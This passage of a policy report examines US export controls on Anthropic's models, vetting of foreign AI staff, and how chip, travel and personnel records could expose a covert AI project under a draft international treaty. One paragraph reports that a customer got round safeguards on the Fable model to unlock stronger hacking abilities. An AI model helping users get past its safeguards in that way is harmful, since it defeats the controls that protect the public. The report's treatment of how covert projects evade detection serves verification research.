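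Exit controls also make it harder for foreign intelligence services to meet a covert program's staff. The Shenzhen project is the most extreme example of how China limits such contact. Huawei employees on chip teams often sleep at their workplace during the week, and those on sensitive tasks have limited use of their phones.

### The American turn to deemed exports

The United States has no comparable power to keep AI researchers in the country. It can use its deemed export rules to restrict what foreigners learn there, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department applied those rules to AI models.

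On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) first reported the letter. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to a company statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers.

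The government's immediate worry was misuse by customers. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), a company that CNN identified as Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the version meant for the public. The workaround supposedly gave users the abilities of Mythos, which is unusually good at exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' models. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after more than two weeks of talks. It reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

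The order was an odd way to hold knowledge in place. A French engineer who had helped build Mythos could no longer use it, but he still knew what he had learned from the work. If the order had led him to resign and join a laboratory in Paris, he would have taken abroad the knowledge it was supposed to protect. The order lasted less than three weeks, so it offers no evidence of how many people would have left.

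#### Barring foreign staff or vetting them

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report in The Information that some officials had discussed going further by barring foreign employees from the most advanced models at American companies. Industry objected, and the executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June did not include the idea. A milder presidential memorandum, issued a week before the Anthropic letter, told security agencies to offer AI companies help with vetting their staff.

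Just Security proposes a system that chip and defence companies have used for decades. Each AI company would write a technology control plan, which sets out who may see controlled information and on what conditions. The checks would become stricter as an employee's access increased:

| Access | Check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government watchlists |
| Unreleased models, or tests of weapons and hacking abilities | Travel to, and contacts and money in, countries of concern |
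| Files that contain a whole model, or the power to switch off its safeguards | Detailed questionnaire and continuous monitoring, as for a security clearance |

The company would also record employees' prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs. A log of opened files is enough in most industries, but it would not capture controlled information that an AI model can generate and that was not in any file, for example during a test of whether the model can help design a weapon.

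Graded vetting would disturb far fewer people than a ban, but reviewers at the middle level would have to distinguish dangerous ties from ordinary family ones. They would check for regular travel to a country of concern and continuing contacts there, and a Chinese researcher who visits his parents every year has both. If reviewers flag all such ties, they come close to screening by nationality, but if they ignore family ties, they may miss the relatives through whom a government could put pressure on him. An American citizen paid by a foreign service may also pass easily.

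State law can also hinder vetting. Most leading American AI companies are in California, where an employer who pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate must tell the candidate and let him request a copy of the report. An expert told the Senate that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because investigators do not want to show a possible spy what they know. Just Security suggests that the government do the sensitive part of the check and give the company only a recommendation. The candidate might then lose the job because of evidence he cannot see or correct, a problem the Iranian physicist Javad Rahighi faced with his UN listing.

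Some Chinese nationals would still need an individual licence, because the exceptions that let companies share certain controlled technology with citizens of partner countries do not cover them. Under American arms regulations, the default is to refuse that licence. Just Security proposes keeping such employees away from tests that try to draw weapons information out of an AI model, but letting them use models for other work.

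Vetting protects files better than it protects skills. A company can prevent all but a few employees from copying a model, and can notice when someone tries. But an engineer who has spent three years training large models knows which methods failed and why, and keeps that knowledge after resigning. California also refuses to enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

### Where the researchers already are

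A rule on foreign staff would affect a large part of the American AI industry. As of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad, according to CSET figures cited by Just Security. A deemed-export rule would cover a smaller share, because the export rules don't treat American citizens or green card holders as foreign persons, wherever they were born or studied.

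It is harder to say how many Chinese researchers work in the United States. MacroPolo, a research group that has since closed, tracked the authors of papers at leading AI conferences by where they took their first degrees. Just Security cites its tracker for the claim that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. The figure does not fit the tracker's 2022 edition, in which 47% of top researchers had first degrees from China and 28% of all top researchers worked there. If nearly everyone in the second group had studied in China, then

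28 ÷ 47 ≈ 60%

of the top researchers educated in China were already working at home, which leaves at most 40% for the United States and everywhere else. In 2019 only 11% of all top researchers worked in China, so the country was keeping or attracting many more of them well before it required anyone to ask for permission to travel.

Most Chinese researchers who go to the United States stay there. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were in 2025. At most 13 had taken their knowledge to China. Barring the whole group to stop those 13 would have turned away almost seven people who stayed for each one who left. The 13 could include someone of exceptional value to a secret project, but nobody could have identified that person in 2019.

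DeepSeek gives the best view of a single Chinese team because it lists the contributors to its papers. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution at Stanford University traced the careers of 201 of them. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. Only 49, about a quarter, had been at an American institution, and most of those had spent one year there. If the United States had refused visas to all 201, about three-quarters would have had the same careers.

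The quarter of DeepSeek's researchers with American experience may have mattered more than their share of the team would suggest, because one person who has seen how a leading laboratory works can teach many others. Zegart and Johnston recorded places and years but did not measure what anyone learned. DeepSeek's researchers could also read American research papers in Hangzhou, which no visa rule could have prevented. A secret Chinese project of similar size could probably find 200 competent people at home, particularly if the government can assign them to it.

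A covert AI project would gain most from the few people who have worked on the largest models at American companies, because those companies now publish little about their methods. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, as its chief AI scientist that December. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* is therefore wrong to say that there have been no publicly reported high-profile moves from Western to Chinese AI companies. To stop such moves, the United States would need something like the orders that once kept Qian Xuesen in Los Angeles.

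A government gains more by keeping someone from leaving if his knowledge goes out of date slowly. AI companies change their methods every few months, so what a researcher knew about one model may be worth much less two years later. ASML's EUV machines have produced light in the same basic way since the first commercial models, which is probably why China will pay $700,000 for an engineer who has already retired.

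## Could movement records expose a covert AI project under an international agreement?

Border records may help a government work out that another country has a secret AI project, though they don't stop an engineer who leaves ASML for Shenzhen from taking his knowledge with him. Several researchers want to use such records to police an international agreement that limits AI development, but no such agreement exists, so their proposals are untested. Shipping records could probably help expose a secret cluster of thousands of chips. They would not reveal a small team that tests new ideas on a single server, and travel records would add little if a state keeps its experts at home.

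### What the draft agreement would ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for the United States and China to lead. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fear that AI much more capable than people would cause human extinction. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the treaty.

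The draft bans training runs that take more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for those that take between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, so it would have been illegal.

Inspectors can enforce such a limit only if they know where the chips are. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would therefore have to be in a facility that the government has declared to a new technical body. Governments would have 120 days to submit a register of these chips and would update it at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within the country, and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner could not report a thousand chips as broken and then secretly repair them.

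The draft also restricts research, because better methods let a developer reach the same result with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The restrictions would cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Governments also could not help with banned research abroad, for example by teaching it or hosting the researchers. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal.

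### Following the chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes customs data analysis among its ten methods. To look for hidden chips, an analyst compares a country's chip imports with the needs of its declared data centres. If the country has declared room for 20,000 chips and imports 60,000, the other 40,000 are unexplained. The suspected country doesn't have to cooperate, because the exporting countries have records too. But Wasil and colleagues note that it can evade the method by making chips at home or using older ones. False customs papers, like those in the chip smuggling cases, would also corrupt the data.

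A chain of custody would be harder to cheat. Every company that handles chips or components would document each transfer and where it stores them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes this system among its verification tools. The chain can start at the factory, because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips. Suppose a server with eight numbered chips leaves an assembly plant in Taiwan. The freight company signs for it, then a warehouse operator, then a data centre in Johor. If the data centre never signs, the warehouse operator has to explain where the server went.

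Inspectors would also need to make sure that chips stay at their registered locations. Scher and Thiergart suggest jointly monitored fences, gates and cameras around data centres. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles similarly allowed inspectors at certain former missile plants to weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile. An AI chip fits in a rucksack, so guards at a data centre would have to search people as well as lorries.

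A treaty would make shipping records easier to interpret. Today, many server shipments to Southeast Asia are legal, and an analyst has to guess which ones will go on to China. Under the draft treaty, any transfer without approval is a violation, so a single undeclared shipment justifies an investigation. This largely avoids the base-rate problem that makes most flags wrong in passenger screening.

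Records on millions of chips will still contain mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that factories have made 5 million chips, owners have registered 4.9 million, and inspectors have certified the destruction of 80,000:

5,000,000 − 4,900,000 − 80,000 = 20,000 chips missing

That is enough for two clusters of 10,000. But if the production total is accurate only to within 1%, it could be off by 50,000 chips, so the gap may be a bookkeeping error. Inspectors would learn more by tracking serial numbers, because they could then ask a particular owner about a particular chip.

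### A secret cluster of 10,000 chips

Suppose a government wants a secret cluster of 10,000 H100s and buys them in consignments of 27 servers, like the one in the Lui smuggling case. If each server holds eight chips:

27 × 8 = 216 chips per consignment

10,000 ÷ 216 ≈ 46 consignments

At the price in that case, about $35,000 a chip, the cluster would cost $350 million. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 10,000 would need

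130 MW × 10,000 ÷ 100,000 = 13 MW

They also cite a 2023 estimate that only about 500 data centres in the world had a capacity above 10 megawatts. The number has surely grown since, but intelligence agencies could still examine every site of that size. The government might avoid the public grid by using a military reactor. Those on some aircraft carriers produce well over 13 megawatts. It could also buy newer chips. If performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 each year, as Scher and Thiergart report, chips two years newer would need about 5 megawatts for the same work.

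The purchases give other governments many chances to notice. If each consignment independently has a 5% chance of alerting somebody, the chance that at least one of the 46 does so is

1 − 0.95⁴⁶ ≈ 91%

A project that needs only one server faces the 5% risk of detection once. The 91% chance of catching at least one of 46 consignments assumes that the risks are independent, so it is too high if the same bribed official clears them all. But shared arrangements like this also help investigators, who may find the other 45 consignments once they catch one.

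Scher and colleagues estimate that 10,000 H100s would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in 1.2 days, so the warning has to come while the government is still collecting chips. The table also gives their estimates for smaller clusters and their ratings of four methods that foreign inspectors could use. A dash means they did not rate the method as useful for a cluster of that size.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach the limit | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring | Supply-chain records | Whistleblowers |
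|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | – | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | – | – | Very useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | – | – | Very useful | Very useful |

The ratings are judgements, not test results, and the one for supply-chain records looks too high for small clusters. Sixteen H100s, for example, fill two servers, which one van can carry. Scher and colleagues rate the same records as only somewhat useful to a country's own authorities for clusters of 100 chips or fewer, although those authorities would see complete sales records and foreign inspectors might see only samples.

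Much AI research needs little computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a 2025 study in which Peter Barnett examined the new methods behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Developers had worked out about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. A secret team could do such work on a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

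The other half needed more, and developers report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in larger ones. A covert project could therefore invent methods on one server but would eventually need many more chips to test them and train a powerful model. Border data could reveal the project at that stage. Scher proposes that inspectors check the training code on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, to keep the project from using declared chips instead.

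If secret research succeeds, the project also needs fewer chips for the final training. At the past rate of improvement, training that first needed 10,000 chips would need about 1,100 two years later. The project could then move its chips in about five consignments instead of 46, and the chance that at least one triggers an alert would fall from 91% to 23%.

### Following the people

Article IX of the draft deals with researchers. Each government would set up an agency to keep in touch with people who work close to the banned subjects and to penalise those who break the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they are employed, and place auditors in organisations that might hide banned work. Travel records could help check what a researcher says, although the article doesn't mention passports or flights. For example, an interviewer could ask why a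 researcher who claims to teach in Toronto flies every month to a city with a military computing centre.

Scher and colleagues think there are few enough leading researchers for tracking their movements to be feasible. They estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They started from a total of 2,708 contributors listed for six well-known models, then allowed for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish enough detail. The people critical to the most advanced models probably number in the hundreds. A wider group of about 70,000 people attends the top AI conferences.

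The choice between these groups matters a great deal. Suppose 50 people have joined a secret project, and a check of job and travel records flags 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else.

| People checked | Correct flags | False flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 technical staff | 40 | about 250 | 14% |
| 70,000 conference attendees | 40 | about 3,500 | 1.1% |

Investigators would interview about seven people from the short list to find one who works on the project, compared with almost 90 from the long list. But the short list works this well only if the project's staff are on it. A government could recruit graduates who have never worked for a leading company or attended a foreign conference, and DeepSeek's experience suggests that they can do excellent work.

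Scher and Thiergart would also track experts in chip design and manufacture, to confirm that they are not helping a covert national project. This may be the most promising use of personnel records, because advanced chip factories are very hard to build without these experts. Such tracking might have revealed the reported recruitment of former ASML engineers for the Shenzhen laboratory. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also includes controls on personnel and access to them among the components of verification.

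Regular interviews could help employees report a secret project when they have no other safe way to do so. A government can block their phones and email, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that officials meet them in person, an idea they credit to the researcher Mauricio Baker. Interviewing every employee would keep anyone who reports the project from standing out.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody does banned AI research, sorted by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. For covert projects, whistleblowers come first, followed by intelligence on known suspects and intelligence to find unknown ones. Travel records could contribute to both kinds of intelligence, but the list does not include a travel ban. The 2025 draft mentions visa bans only as a way to pressure a government or group already under suspicion. A travel ban would make detection harder, since a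 researcher who cannot travel has fewer chances to meet a foreign official or defect. The draft calls for governments to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, safe-conduct papers and a secure route out.

### If the experts never leave home

A state can avoid creating international travel records by staffing a covert project with people who stay in the country. A researcher who moves from a company in Beijing to a military site in Sichuan doesn't cross a border, so foreign governments get no passport record, visa application or passenger list.

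Researchers' absence from places where they used to appear may expose a covert AI project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he took this as a sign of a secret bomb project. An analyst could look for AI researchers who stop publishing, miss conferences they used to attend and leave their listed jobs. China's exit controls make this harder because researchers at ordinary companies may also stop travelling, and commercial secrecy can likewise stop them from publishing. If most experts disappear from view for innocent reasons, an analyst can learn very little from the absence of a few more.

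Inspectors would then have to rely mostly on interviews and employment checks inside the country. If a government could not produce a named researcher for an interview, inspectors would have a reason to investigate further.

Exit controls would also weaken the draft's protection for whistleblowers. The draft forbids governments from restricting a whistleblower's movement in retaliation, but a person who needs permission to travel must request it from the government he wants to report. Safe-conduct papers from another country don't help if a border officer has orders to stop him. He might still use an anonymous reporting channel, but at much greater risk than if he could report from abroad.

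### If the chips are already in the country

A covert project could use chips that the country imported before the agreement, which wouldn't have to cross its border again. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, which would be enough for 10 to 100 secret clusters of 10,000 chips. China also makes its own AI chips, which never pass through foreign customs.

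Old sales records could help investigators find some of these chips. Under the draft agreement, manufacturers and distributors would hand over their records for the previous few years, and investigators would compare the buyers with the new registers. Even a classified government project probably bought its chips through a traceable company. If a trading firm bought 2,000 chips in 2024 and no register lists them, investigators could start with that firm. For domestically made chips, inspectors would have to monitor the factories and the supply of chipmaking machines.

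Hidden chips also wear out or become outdated within a few years, and the project would then have to obtain replacements under the new rules. That offers little protection if 10,000 H100s can break the limit in just over a day. AI chips look like any other computers from a distance, and Scher and Thiergart expect missing ones to be hard to find, so governments would do better to start their inventories early.

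If other evidence points to a hidden site, the draft allows a challenge inspection, in which the host country must let foreign inspectors into the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave, which makes it harder to drive the chips away. However, an inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would still arouse suspicion, and both countries would still have their own intelligence services.

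### If AI systems do the research

Personnel tracking and whistleblowing both depend on a secret project needing many skilled people. AI systems are starting to take over some of the work these people do. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these percentages. Also in September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had achieved an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

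These companies have an interest in reporting progress, and other evidence suggests that people are still necessary. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A covert project in late 2026 would probably still need experts to choose problems and judge results, though it might need fewer engineers.

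A smaller staff means fewer people who might talk. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others:

200 people: 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

20 people: 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

5 people: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

Wasil and colleagues list keeping the organisation small as one way to evade whistleblowers. Until now, a smaller staff has also meant slower work. If AI systems can do the work of the 180 people a small project goes without, it can stay small without losing much speed, and whistleblowing, the best method of detecting covert projects, becomes much weaker.

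Scher thinks automation would help inspectors in one respect, because monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Software could scan everything that models on declared chips do and flag banned research, but it would not cover models on undeclared chips. A capable model is also easy to copy and send abroad as a file, which leaves no customs record.

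Monitoring would therefore have to shift from people to chips. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project mainly needs a capable model and the chips to run it. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so even a small undeclared cluster could be enough. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues want the agreement to begin before AI systems can automate AI research. If it begins later, inspectors will have to detect much smaller chip purchases from shipping records.

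### Combining weak signals

No single record is likely to prove that a secret project exists. Harack and colleagues regard all verification tools as imperfect, and Wasil and colleagues compare combining them to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, so that one slice covers the holes in another.

The earlier example with 5,000 researchers shows how much a second signal can add. Job and travel records flagged 40 of the 50 people on the secret project and about 250 others. Suppose investigators then check those people against another source, such as payments from front companies, which also catches 80% of project staff and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

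correct flags = 80% × 40 = 32

false flags = 5% × 250 ≈ 12

share of flags that are right = 32 ÷ 44 ≈ 73%

The share of correct flags rises from 14% to 73%, but the investigators miss 18 of the project's 50 staff instead of 10. They may need to find only one or two staff to expose the project.

Combining two sources of evidence helps less if both are wrong for the same reasons. A researcher on parental leave may stop publishing, travelling and going to the office all at once, so three records of her absence are hardly better than one. Combining signs that usually have different causes works better, such as an unexplained purchase of servers, a new power line and the disappearance of several chip experts from one city. A government would have to deceive customs officers, satellite analysts and the experts' former colleagues to hide all three.

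Investigators must be able to discount coincidences, which American officials failed to do when they took Iraq's aluminium tubes as evidence of a nuclear weapons programme. A warehouse with a large power supply and a delivery of servers may belong to an ordinary company that forgot to register. An inspection could settle whether it does in a day, if the host country agrees to one.

### What tracking could do to researchers

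A list of a country's AI experts, with their jobs, contacts and travel, would help find a secret project, but it would also help a security service find a scientist who criticises the government or plans to emigrate. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the 28 mechanisms for political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. Whistleblower channels carry little of this risk because people choose to use them.

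The draft's safeguards can conflict with its purpose. The draft lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign officials. But a researcher is unlikely to describe a secret government project with an official of that government in the room. If the official leaves, the researcher may later be accused of spying.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. They think that if a company builds a superintelligence it can control, perhaps one to ten people could hold unmatched power. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, international control and openness about how governments use those powers. Their comparison will persuade people who already expect superintelligence soon, but those who consider it distant or unlikely have much less reason to accept a permanent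 register of scientists, particularly in a country where no court could stop the police from using the register.

Chip shipping records are much less intrusive than travel records. A record that 216 chips went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur reveals almost nothing about anyone's politics or family. Governments could therefore collect shipping records widely and request a person's travel records only when other evidence points to that person. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches of property and computers, and the same judge could decide on requests for travel records.
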